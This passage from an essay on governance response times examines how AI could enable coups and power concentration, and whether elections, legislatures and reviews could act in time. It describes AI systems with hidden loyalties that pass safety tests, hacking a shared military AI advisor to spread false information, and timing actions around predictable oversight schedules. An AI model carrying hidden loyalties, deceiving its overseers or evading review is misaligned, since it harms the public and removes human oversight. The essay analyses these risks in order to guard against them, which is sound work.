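Before Hungarians voted their leader out, Davidson also named Hungary as perhaps the best recent example of a leader gradually removing the checks on his power.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. By January 2012 Hungary had a new constitution and new electoral rules. The legal core of the change took about twenty months and happened in public, through votes in parliament. Fidesz then won the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022.

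Fidesz lost the election on 12 April 2026, a result that Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory* (2026) describes as the end of sixteen years of Orbán's rule. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by the democracy campaigners D-Hub, Magyar's party Tisza won 55.3% of the vote to Fidesz's 36.7%, on a turnout of 79%. That gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats.

The size of Tisza's majority mattered as much as its victory. Amending the constitution takes 133 votes, and Tisza had eight to spare. With ten fewer seats, Magyar would have become prime minister without the power to change Orbán's constitution or remove many of his appointees. Instead he could use Orbán's own methods. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, reviewed Magyar's first hundred days and found him forcing out Orbán loyalists, including the state president. The electoral rules, which Fidesz had written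 to favour the largest party, also helped Tisza in 2026.

Orbán's attempted power grab in Hungary never reached the point of no return, because an ordinary election removed him. Some of the damage remains. Tisza has promised a new constitution after twelve to eighteen months of drafting and a referendum. *Hungary After Orbán* (de Kergolay, 2026) argues that the real test is whether Tisza builds a system that no leader can capture again. The powers that let Magyar undo Orbán's work quickly would also be useful to another leader like Orbán. Orbán himself has not retired, and in September he announced that the "phase of peace" with the new government was over (Vidović, 2026, *Politička bomba u Mađarskoj, vratio se Viktor Orban*).

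The case is good evidence that a slow power grab gives voters time to respond, but not that they will use it. They had four chances after the new constitution and did not use the first three.

### What AI would remove

All these plotters depended on other people, which slowed them down or stopped them. The Soviet plotters of 1991 commanded far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would refuse. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the broadcasts but still lost because officers loyal to the government arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites the case against Singh because loyalty seems to have mattered more there than broadcasting. For the AI question, the case is another example of people refusing to cooperate. Hadshar told Qureshi that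 anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many willing people, which limits how crazy the project can be.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could lift this limit. They have in mind systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could run robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three ways such systems would make a coup easier.

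An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army buys robots to replace soldiers in the middle of a crisis. The president argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. Some of the robots will then carry out illegal orders. Open loyalty mostly shortens execution, since the leader no longer has to persuade officers that the coup will win. It also makes consolidation more secure, because the leader can eventually replace even the people who helped. It does little to shorten preparation, because the army has to buy the robots first, and people will argue about it.

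AI systems could also have *hidden loyalties*, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses them. The most likely culprit is the head of an AI company that has automated its research. The chief executive could tell the AI systems doing the research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually the company would sell a descendant to the military. Hidden loyalties would conceal some, and perhaps all, of the preparation for a power grab, and could also shorten its execution. Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalty in 10% of the military's AI systems might be enough to seize power, provided that the other 90% are built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Their inaction would let the plotter win, even though it seems like the safe choice for a system that is unsure who is in charge.

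The last danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading AI projects, and expects executives or senior officials to keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves, often for sound safety reasons. Someone with that access could get better political advice than all their opponents, break into military networks, or design new weapons without hiring engineers who might talk. This danger shortens preparation the most. Building an army has always been slow and visible, but a single project with advanced AI might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

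Exclusive access also makes it hard to say when preparation began. Forethought suggests that many people who could seize power would do so only if the opportunity came without their seeking it. An executive might collect everything needed for a coup while running an ordinary company and decide to use it only later, so even a perfect investigation before that decision would find no plot.

### Concentration without a coup

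Hadshar described to Qureshi a broader version of her scenario of an AI company gaining power through a government council. AI companies, chip makers and a few governments become much more capable than everyone else, as though each had suddenly hired millions of tireless workers. They use the advantage for ordinary purposes such as making deals and influencing opinion. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from the big technology companies' AI systems, which are biased towards candidates who suit those companies. Few people have jobs, so the candidates compete to offer the best state payments. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

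Forethought describes another mechanism that works just as slowly. Governments funded by oil often become less accountable because they do not need their citizens' taxes. A government that raised most of its revenue by taxing AI companies could become less accountable for the same reason.

A gradual shift of power has no execution stage, so nobody can say when the time to respond began. A historian might later identify the last election that could still have changed who made decisions about AI, but it would have seemed ordinary to the people voting in it. More time does not help much when there is no event to respond to.

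Hungary offers some comfort. Orbán had the advantage in much of the media, and his campaign used AI-made propaganda, which *Breaking the Spell* judges a failure. Magyar got around this by visiting more than 700 towns and villages. Hadshar would answer that voters in her scenario can't avoid the biased systems so easily, because events and information move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She also worries less about the general public than about journalists and judges, who need reliable information to do their work. But she accepts that AI might help a majority organise faster than ever before.

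### Would the channels have time?

The argument's first premise was that a jump or a power grab could be complete within months. For power grabs, that depends on whether the months spent preparing are counted.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: a command structure that gives one leader too much control, hidden loyalties, hacking, and secretly building a new force. The first three work only if the armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons widely, so much of the preparation would be hard to hide. Qureshi objects that armies buy new technology slowly, which is largely true in peacetime. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Armies get new weapons much faster in wartime. Ukraine built more than a million small drones in 2024, the third year of the full-scale invasion,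 but people still flew nearly all of them. An army that replaced its soldiers at Ukraine's pace would take several years, long enough for several budgets and probably an election.

In Forethought's illustration, even the secret build-up is largely visible. A company automates its research, raises trillions of dollars and covers the country in factories and general-purpose robots. The government sees this and tries to break the company up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones only after that. The public would have known about the factories for a long time, but not what they were for.

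That is a serious problem for the channels, because they respond to what people think is happening. Voters would see the army buying robots and shareholders would see the company building factories, and neither would be evidence of a crime. Robots with hidden loyalties would pass their safety tests, which would make the purchase look even better. The years of warning would help only if someone recognised the warning.

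Other routes may have no visible step at all. One of Forethought's scenarios closely fits Singh's theory. Most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and a few plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. The plotters would not need a radio station to spread this message. The armed forces would only need to have adopted some software, which is a much smaller step than replacing soldiers with robots.

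The hack might not work. In Turkey the plotters took over a major television station and failed anyway, and Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can no longer silence every other source. An officer who read that the coup had already succeeded could phone a colleague to check. Hidden loyalties are also hard to plant in AI models for now. Forethought wrote in 2025 that the deceptive behaviour researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover, and that planting it in a leading model without anyone noticing would be very hard. The difficulty depends on having many human researchers who could notice. People still run the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the danger grows as companies replace them with AI.

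The plausible windows therefore range from hours to decades, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Kind of grab | Likely time to the point of no return | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup, from the first open move | Hours to about a week for control; often reversible later | Strong for the speed, from many documented cases. The plotting beforehand can take years. |
| Elected leader removes the checks quickly | Two months to two years | Moderate. Germany fits, but it is an extreme case, and Peru never got there. |
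| Elected leader removes them slowly | A decade or more, if ever | Moderate. Venezuela and Hungary ended differently. |
| Leader automates the army, then uses it | Several years of visible change, then hours | Fair for the years, from how slowly armies buy weapons. No army has yet automated this far. |
| Hidden loyalties or exclusive access | Months, perhaps with no recognisable warning | Weak. It rests on argument and on forecasts of AI progress. |
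| Gradual concentration | Years to decades, with no clear start | Weak. Hadshar offers scenarios, and no country has gone through one. |

The claim that a power grab could be over before any of the four channels can respond depends mostly on the row for hidden loyalties and exclusive access. A military coup is even faster, but coups are an old danger that rich democracies have mostly avoided because their soldiers would refuse to take part.

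## Measuring how long a channel takes to respond

Plotters have tried to take over countries in a single night, while Orbán had sixteen years, so a channel fast enough to check one attempt can be far too slow for another. The *window* is the time from the start of a jump or a grab to its point of no return, and a channel's response time has to fit inside it. Response time has four parts: the notice lag, the wait for a *decision point* (an occasion on which the channel can bind the holder, such as an election day), the time people take to decide, and the *effect lag* between their decision and a change in what the holder does.

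Suppose the owners of a block of flats pay a managing agent to look after the building. On 1 March the agent starts overpaying a friend's firm for the cleaning. The owners find out at the end of June, when the accounts arrive, so the notice lag is four months. They can dismiss the agent only at their annual meeting on 1 November, so they wait another four months. At the meeting they argue and ask for quotes from other agents, and two weeks later they vote to dismiss the agent. Under the contract, the dismissal takes effect three months after the vote, which is the effect lag. The agent leaves in the middle of February, eleven and a half months after the overpaying began.

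Shortening one part of the response time doesn't always shorten the total. Earlier news helps only when it lets people act at an earlier decision point. If the accounts had arrived in April, the owners would still have waited until November. If the accounts had arrived in December, the owners would have waited almost a year for the next meeting.

A late response is often good enough too. The owners can sue to get their money back. But if the agent also had the authority to sell the shared garden and sold it in September, a unanimous vote in November would not undo the sale.

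Economists have long divided delays in a similar way. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman, who doubted that governments could smooth out booms and recessions, on three lags. *The three lags on monetary policy* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2015) defines them as the time to recognise a need for action, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects. Friedman did not list the wait for a meeting separately, probably because central bankers hardly have to wait. The committee that sets American interest rates meets eight times a year and can confer by phone in between. Voters can't do that, so for them the wait can easily be the longest part.

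*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a test for what counts as a government response to robots. Changing an enforceable obligation or opening a formal regulatory review counts, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. The test for responses to an AI holder should be stricter, because a company can carry on as before while a regulator reviews it. The effect lag ends when the holder's conduct changes or the holder loses control.

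### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Lawyers call the tendency of law to fall behind technology "the pacing problem", according to Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, quoted in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by having it compute for longer when it answers a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

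The *Collingridge dilemma* is about when to make rules for a technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it will need. Once the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that change has become, in David Collingridge's words, "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised it and suggested ways to keep a technology controllable.

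Both problems concern rules for a technology. Removing someone from power is a different task, and parts of it are easier. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive without understanding the company's models or agreeing on a threshold for computing power. Hungarians voted Orbán out under electoral rules his own party had written, without needing a new law.

It is harder in another way. A rule that comes ten years late can still do some good, and Collingridge argued that late change is costly, not that it is impossible. But after a point of no return, a vote to remove the holder achieves nothing.

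The problems overlap when a channel can act only by producing rules. Voters can't dismiss the head of a private AI company, but they can elect politicians who may then pass a law. For a company, the effect lag of an election therefore includes all the slowness that Marchant describes. For a government that controls its own AI, the effect lag ends when the government leaves office.

### The chance that a scheduled channel acts in time

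Suppose decision points come every $P$ months, and a window of $D$ months opens at a random moment. The wait until the next decision point is then equally likely to be anything from zero to $P$ months. The channel gets to act if that wait is no longer than $D$, so

$$\text{chance} = \frac{D}{P}$$

with a maximum of 1. A four-yearly election, for example, falls inside a twelve-month window only if the window opens during the last 12 of the 48 months between elections, which is a chance of one in four.

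The table uses windows of 4 and 12 months, the periods for which Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress AI could make after full automation. It counts only the wait, not any other lag.

| Channel | Months between decision points | 4-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-yearly treaty review | 60 | 7% | 20% |
| Four-yearly election | 48 | 8% | 25% |
| Two-yearly election | 24 | 17% | 50% |
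| Annual shareholder meeting | 12 | 33% | 100% |

These figures are too generous, because people need time to learn what is happening and prepare. Call that time $a$, and let $b$ be the effect lag. A decision point that comes less than $a$ months after the window opens is too early to use. One that comes in the last $b$ months is too late, because the decision would take effect after the point of no return. That leaves a stretch of $D - a - b$ months in which a decision point is any use, and

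$$\text{chance} = \frac{D - a - b}{P}$$

which counts as zero if it comes out negative and as 1 if it comes out above 1. The time to decide has no letter of its own because a ballot or a meeting usually takes a day. Longer deliberation beforehand belongs in $a$, and counting or disputing the votes afterwards belongs in $b$.

American shareholders must submit proposals roughly five months before an annual meeting. With $a = 5$ and $b = 0$, their chance of acting within a four-month window is zero instead of 33%, and their chance within a twelve-month window is $(12 - 5)/12$, or 58%, instead of 100%.

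For a US presidential election, $b$ is about 2.5 months, the time from early November to the inauguration on 20 January. If voters and candidates need three months to learn of the problem and campaign on it, the chance is $(12 - 3 - 2.5)/48$, or 14%, for a twelve-month window and again zero for a four-month window. Three months is an optimistic guess, given that 113 days passed between the cutoff date of Anthropic's August risk report and METR's published doubts about it.

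Lags matter most when the window is short. If the window is four months, neither an annual meeting with five months' notice nor an election with these lags can respond in time, however often they are held. Even monthly elections would not help if it still took five and a half months for voters to find out, campaign and install a new government.

For a random start, the response time averages $a + P/2 + b$, which is 11 months for the annual meeting and about two and a half years for the presidential election. Its maximum is $a + P + b$, or 17 months for the meeting and nearly four and a half years for the election.

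### When the holder chooses the starting moment

These calculations assume that the holder starts at a random time, but a holder who wants to avoid the channel can choose when to start, because the dates of elections, annual meetings and treaty reviews are public. A holder who begins the day after one of these events has $P$ months until the next, so the channel has no chance of acting in time whenever $D$ is shorter than $P$. Every percentage below 100 in the table then becomes zero. The annual meeting, the only channel still at 100 percent, also falls to zero if the holder needs eleven months instead of twelve.

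The lags give the holder even more time. Suppose a company meets every May and accepts shareholder proposals until December. If a chief executive starts in late December, after the deadline, shareholders can't raise the matter at the May meeting and have to wait for the next one, 17 months after the start.

There is good evidence that people exploit published schedules. The US Environmental Protection Agency let many sites measure particles in the air only once every six days, and it published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. The air around these sites held 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day.

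The average gap is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. On days when the monitors were running, cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less. So officials and polluters cheated mostly when a bad reading would have had consequences for them. Somebody planning to take over a company or a government has far more at stake than a county with dirty air, though a takeover is also much harder to schedule than a factory shift.

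How freely a holder can choose its timing depends on what it is doing. A company can decide when to start a training run, but it can't decide when its researchers will discover something, and it would lose ground to rivals if it held back a discovery until after the annual meeting. A plotter has more freedom over timing. An elected leader doesn't need to choose, because a new term starts just after a decision point. Orbán's party took about twenty months to replace Hungary's constitution and electoral rules. If that period had started at a random time, there would have been a 42% chance of an election during it. But it started with an election victory in April 2010, so the next election was four years away.

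One defence is to make the timing of inspections unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies a game in which an inspector has a few inspections to use over many periods, and a violator, who can count them as they happen, can break the rules in at most one period. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the violator complies as long as any inspections remain. Publishing the schedule in advance removes this advantage.

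Suppose a review is unpredictable, with a one in twelve chance of happening in any given month, so that it happens about once a year. Ignoring lags, it would fall inside a four-month window 29% of the time and a twelve-month window 65% of the time, whenever the holder began. If the holder began at a random time, a review on a fixed annual date would do better, falling inside those windows 33% and 100% of the time. But a holder who chose when to begin could always avoid the fixed date if the window was shorter than a year.

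Inspections can be unannounced, but a fair election can't be held on a random day because candidates need to campaign. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviewers working inside AI companies, warns that a predictable schedule gives a company time to curate documents or influence how its staff behave. It points out that nuclear, drug and food inspectors already make unannounced visits. Surprise inspections can shorten the notice lag, but voters and shareholders would still have to wait for their scheduled dates.

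### What the formula leaves out

Some channels have no schedule. Investors can sell a company's shares on any working day, so $P$ is close to zero, and the formula gives 100% for any window longer than $a + b$. That figure measures only how quickly markets can respond and doesn't include the strength of the response.

An event, such as a new model passing a threshold, can also trigger a review. The company then can't time its actions around a scheduled date, but it usually has to tell the reviewers that the event has occurred, so the wait for a review depends on its honesty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the two sides may also disagree about whether the event calls for a review.

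An emergency session replaces the wait for the next scheduled one with the time it takes to call members together. In 2024, South Korea's parliament voted down martial law within hours. If members can meet within a week, $P$ hardly matters, and the response time is mostly the notice period plus the time a decision takes to come into effect. But this requires that someone knows there is an emergency and that whoever can call a session is free to do so.

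The holder may also control the calendar. The Enabling Act passed 52 days after Hitler's appointment. A random window of that length would have about a 4% chance of containing an election held every four years. This one contained an election because Hitler had asked Hindenburg to call it, expecting to win with the police on his side. The formula counts that election as a channel acting in time, because it gives only the chance that a decision point arrives, whatever people then decide. It would count the three elections that Orbán won after 2012 in the same way. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the chance that a channel works.

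Gradual power grabs cause the most trouble because nobody can say when the window opened. If it is twenty years long, the formula gives 100% for every channel in the table, even if nobody notices anything. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving the goods while people go on picking and packing. The change is hard to see because employment statistics show the same jobs as before. Liu also points out that institutions can respond quickly to everything they see and still lag badly if they see only a small part of what is going on. Outsiders are in much the same position when companies keep their best models to themselves.

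### Six doublings before the next presidential election

Americans elected a new House of Representatives on 3 November 2026. Two days later, METR published its assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic. Nothing suggests the timing was deliberate, but it left voters with almost the longest possible wait until the next election for either the House or the presidency, on 7 November 2028.

That is about 23 months from early December 2026. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If this time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's recent figures suggest, it will double about six times by then, growing roughly 64-fold to more than a year of full-time work.

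This is an extrapolation, and the trend has already changed once. METR's earlier estimate put the doubling time at around seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, task length would double only about three times before the election, growing from one working week to about eight.

The measurements are also less certain than the curve suggests. In January, METR had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the count stays at six or seven. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either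 way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger experts, which could change the doubling time.

A trend that is robust in past data can still end, and Naam already sees much slower progress inside OpenAI. Others expect six to be too few. Cotra notes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, long before Americans vote again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is unsure whether it will compound, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments may slow the feedback from AI research into better AI. Even if that feedback is weak, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

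## Elections and legislatures

The next handover between US presidents will last 74 days, during which the outgoing president keeps all the powers of the office. At the pace METR has recently measured, the time horizon of the best AI models would grow by about 60% in that time. The wait was longer before a constitutional amendment moved inaugurations from March to January. Franklin Roosevelt won in November 1932 but could do nothing about the banks failing across the country until he took office the following March.

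It can take more than one election to change Congress. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives every two years, but senators serve six-year terms, and only about a third of their seats come up at each election. A party can win the House by a landslide and still need another election, two years later, to get the Senate votes for a law.

In a parliamentary system, voters elect a parliament and the parliament decides who governs, so a government can fall between elections. British governments can go five years without a general election, but James Callaghan's government lost a confidence vote by a margin of one on 28 March 1979. Britain voted on 3 May, and Margaret Thatcher became prime minister the next day, 37 days after the confidence vote.

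Coalition politics can erase that advantage. Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, lost a confidence vote on 16 December 2024. Germany held an election ten weeks later, the parties negotiated for another ten, and his successor took office 141 days after the confidence vote. Belgium once went 541 days after an election without a new government. The German parliament can act much faster when a majority already agrees on a successor, because it can replace the chancellor in a single vote. The constitution requires only 48 hours between the motion and the vote. Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt this way in 1982.

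Chinese citizens vote directly only for local assemblies, so elections can't check the Chinese government or, through it, Chinese AI companies.

### From a bill to a rule that binds a company

Elections reach private companies only through new law, and four recent laws show how long that takes.

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a bill in February 2024 that would have made developers guard against catastrophes caused by their largest models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which dealt mostly with whistleblowers until he added rules on safety transparency in July. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. That was six months after Wiener added the transparency rules, twelve months after he introduced SB 53 and almost two years after he introduced the first bill.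 I would count from the first bill, since Californians who wanted such a law in early 2024 had to wait that long for one.

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it in December. Its duties begin in January 2027, 22 months after the bill was introduced. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Most of it also takes effect in January 2027, but large developers will not need annual independent audits until 2028.

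The European Union has been slowest. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had hardly considered. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Commission had proposed the amendment eight months earlier, in November 2025, while the duties will begin more than six and a half years after it proposed the Act.

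| Law | Signed | Duties begin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; audits in 2028 | 5 months; 17 months for audits |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | June 2024 | December 2027; August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | about 3½ years; about 4 years |

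Legislators choose the gap in the last column and could set it at a week, but the bargaining beforehand is harder to shorten. These laws are also mild. The three American ones mostly make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, which shortens the notice lag but doesn't change who is in charge. New York's law covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, which would not deter an executive who was trying to take over the country.

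### What the 2026 midterms changed

In September 2026, weeks before an election, Congress was not close to passing a federal AI safety law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed this partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress might plausibly have passed before the election was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs.

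On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their best result since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They also won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats.

The Democrats' majorities in both chambers take effect only when the new Congress meets at noon on 3 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Democrats Will Hold Majorities in Both Chambers of Congress*, 2026), 61 days after the vote. Until then the old Congress sits, and any bill it has not passed by that date dies. From January, Democrats can investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and, in the Senate, block the president's nominees. The election does not by itself reverse anything the president has already done (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026).

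Investigations are probably the quickest of these powers. A committee chair can call witnesses and demand documents from an AI company in the first weeks of the session, without the president's agreement. New laws are harder to pass. Revell (2026) stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the House that is 290 members if everyone votes, 32 more than the Democrats' confirmed total.

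Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more hopeful. He expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If the Democrats end up with 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. He thinks Trump might sign it, too, because the defeat could lead him to change advisers and because AI companies are toning down their opposition. He wrote this the morning after the election, which may have made him too optimistic. Even if he is right and Trump signs a bill in April 2027, its duties would not bind companies until July 2027 if the delay between signing and taking effect were like California's, or April 2028 if it were like New York's. That is 8 or 17 months after the election, or between two and five doublings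 of the time horizon at the current pace.

The midterms were also a poor measure of what Americans think about AI. Hashim says AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local contests. People voted on prices, Trump and much else, rather than mainly on candidates' views on AI. AI executives, meanwhile, can make their views heard between elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a pro-Trump campaign group in 2025. Franzen cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated wording that ended up in September's White House agreement with AI companies, which relies on voluntary commitments. But Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the AI industry, lost the only competitive midterm race it entered.

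Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures about data centres on the 3 November ballot. Supporters of limits won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Five places banned data centres completely, twelve adopted partial bans, and three towns in Maine imposed six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, so the 40 wins overstate the legal effect.

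Combined with what state governments may do, these votes could have a large effect. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But the votes apply only to data centres that have not been built, and a company can build in the next county instead. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a software intelligence explosion runs on chips the company already has, which the votes do not affect. The votes may usefully slow the growth of computing power over several years, but they could not interrupt an explosion that was already under way.

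State legislatures may matter more. Bonatesta reports that Democrats won majorities in at least eleven more state chambers, including the Texas House. State legislatures wrote the three American laws in the table above, so more such laws will probably follow unless a federal law overrides them.

### Ways to act between elections

Some American states let voters *recall* an official, which means holding a special election on whether to remove them before their term ends. Californians began a petition against Governor Gray Davis in February 2003, three months after re-electing him. They voted to remove him on 7 October, and Arnold Schwarzenegger took over in November. The process took nine months, and when it began the next regular election was more than three years away. Americans cannot recall a president or a member of Congress.

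They depend on impeachment instead, in which the House accuses an official and the Senate decides whether to remove them. The House can act very quickly. It impeached Trump on 13 January 2021, one week after his supporters attacked the Capitol. The Senate did not vote until February, after he had left office, and fell ten votes short of the two-thirds needed to convict. The Senate has never removed a president. In the new Senate, Democrats with 54 to 56 seats would need 11 to 13 Republican votes to convict.

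Legislatures can also pass laws quickly, sometimes to deal with a single company. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of the steelworks at Scunthorpe, in England, was about to let its blast furnaces run out of raw materials. The furnaces were days from going cold, after which they might never have worked again. The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April. By that evening Parliament had passed a law allowing ministers to give the company orders, and officials were on the site. This is the best evidence I know that a government that can act only through new law need not act slowly. It helped that everybody understood the danger and that the government had a large majority.

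The United States tried something similar with TikTok and got a very different result. In the spring of 2024 Congress took 50 days to pass a law banning the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. Trump took office the day after the deadline, ordered his officials not to enforce the law, and kept extending the deadline. The sale went through in January 2026, 22 months after the bill appeared. Whoever runs the government can stretch the effect lag almost at will, which is a problem if the government holds the AI or is friendly with the holder.

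### South Korea, 2024 to 2025

South Korea is the best-documented case of a legislature defeating a power grab. In September 2024 Kim Min-seok, an opposition member of the National Assembly, claimed that President Yoon Suk Yeol was thinking of declaring martial law. He pointed out that Yoon had filled the top security jobs with old schoolmates and allies. According to AFP's *24 hours of chaos* (2024), most people dismissed this as fantasy. One political commentator later apologised on a talk show for having called it nonsense.

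Around October, drones flew secretly over Pyongyang. Prosecutors charged Yoon only in November 2025, more than a year later, accusing him of ordering the flights to provoke North Korea and give himself a pretext. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeals court reduced his sentence for this from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. The guess made before the coup was therefore correct, but it was not proven until long after.

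At 10:24 pm on Tuesday 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in an unannounced television address, saying it would protect the country from "communist forces". His decree banned political activity, including votes in the National Assembly. But the constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, so at least 151 of the 300 members had to get into the building and vote to end it.

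To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law* (2024) describes how legislators reached the Assembly. Sixteen minutes after the broadcast, opposition leader Lee Jae-myung was streaming live video of his drive there and asking people to come, and thousands did. The police had orders to seal the place off, so Lee climbed a fence, and protesters lifted another member over one. Wi Sung-lac, who was 70, put on a face mask and a hunter's cap and had his driver collect him from a 7-Eleven in case soldiers stopped him near his home. Special forces landed by helicopter from about half past midnight and smashed windows to get in, while staff piled furniture against the doors.

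Members shouted at the speaker to hurry. He refused to skip any steps, because Yoon, a former prosecutor, might have used a procedural mistake to dismiss the result. At 1:03 am the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 of the votes coming from Yoon's own party. Soon afterwards the soldiers began to leave. At 4:29 am Yoon said on television that he would comply.

Removing Yoon took much longer. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the first attempt failed on 7 December when nearly all of his party stayed away and the speaker declared the motion invalid (Korea Times, 2024). Under Korean law, the Assembly cannot reconsider a rejected bill in the same session, so the opposition filed a new motion in a new session. It passed on 14 December and suspended Yoon immediately. The prime minister became acting president, but the Assembly impeached him too after 13 days (International IDEA,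 2024). Weeks after his own impeachment, Yoon was still using the presidential guards to resist arrest, one of the offences for which he received a seven-year sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld (Kim, 2026).

South Korea's Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses over 11 hearings and deliberated for 38 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unanimous Decision by Constitutional Court Justices* (2025). On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. Voters elected Lee president on 3 June.

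| Step | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|
| Assembly votes to end martial law | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| Yoon agrees to lift it | 6 hours 5 minutes |
| Assembly impeaches and suspends Yoon | 11 days |
| Constitutional Court removes him | 122 days |
| Voters elect a successor | 182 days |
| A court sentences him to life for insurrection | 443 days |

The last line uses the date in Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026). Yoon has appealed his sentence. Without the impeachment, South Koreans would have had to wait until March 2027 to choose a new president.

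An ordinary election in April 2024 had also helped, by giving the opposition a large majority in South Korea's National Assembly. When the Assembly voted against martial law eight months later, 172 of the votes came from outside President Yoon's party, enough to pass the motion without any of his party's members. If his party had held the majority, the result would have depended on how many of its members were willing to climb a fence to vote against their own president.

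### Would this work against an AI-assisted attempt?

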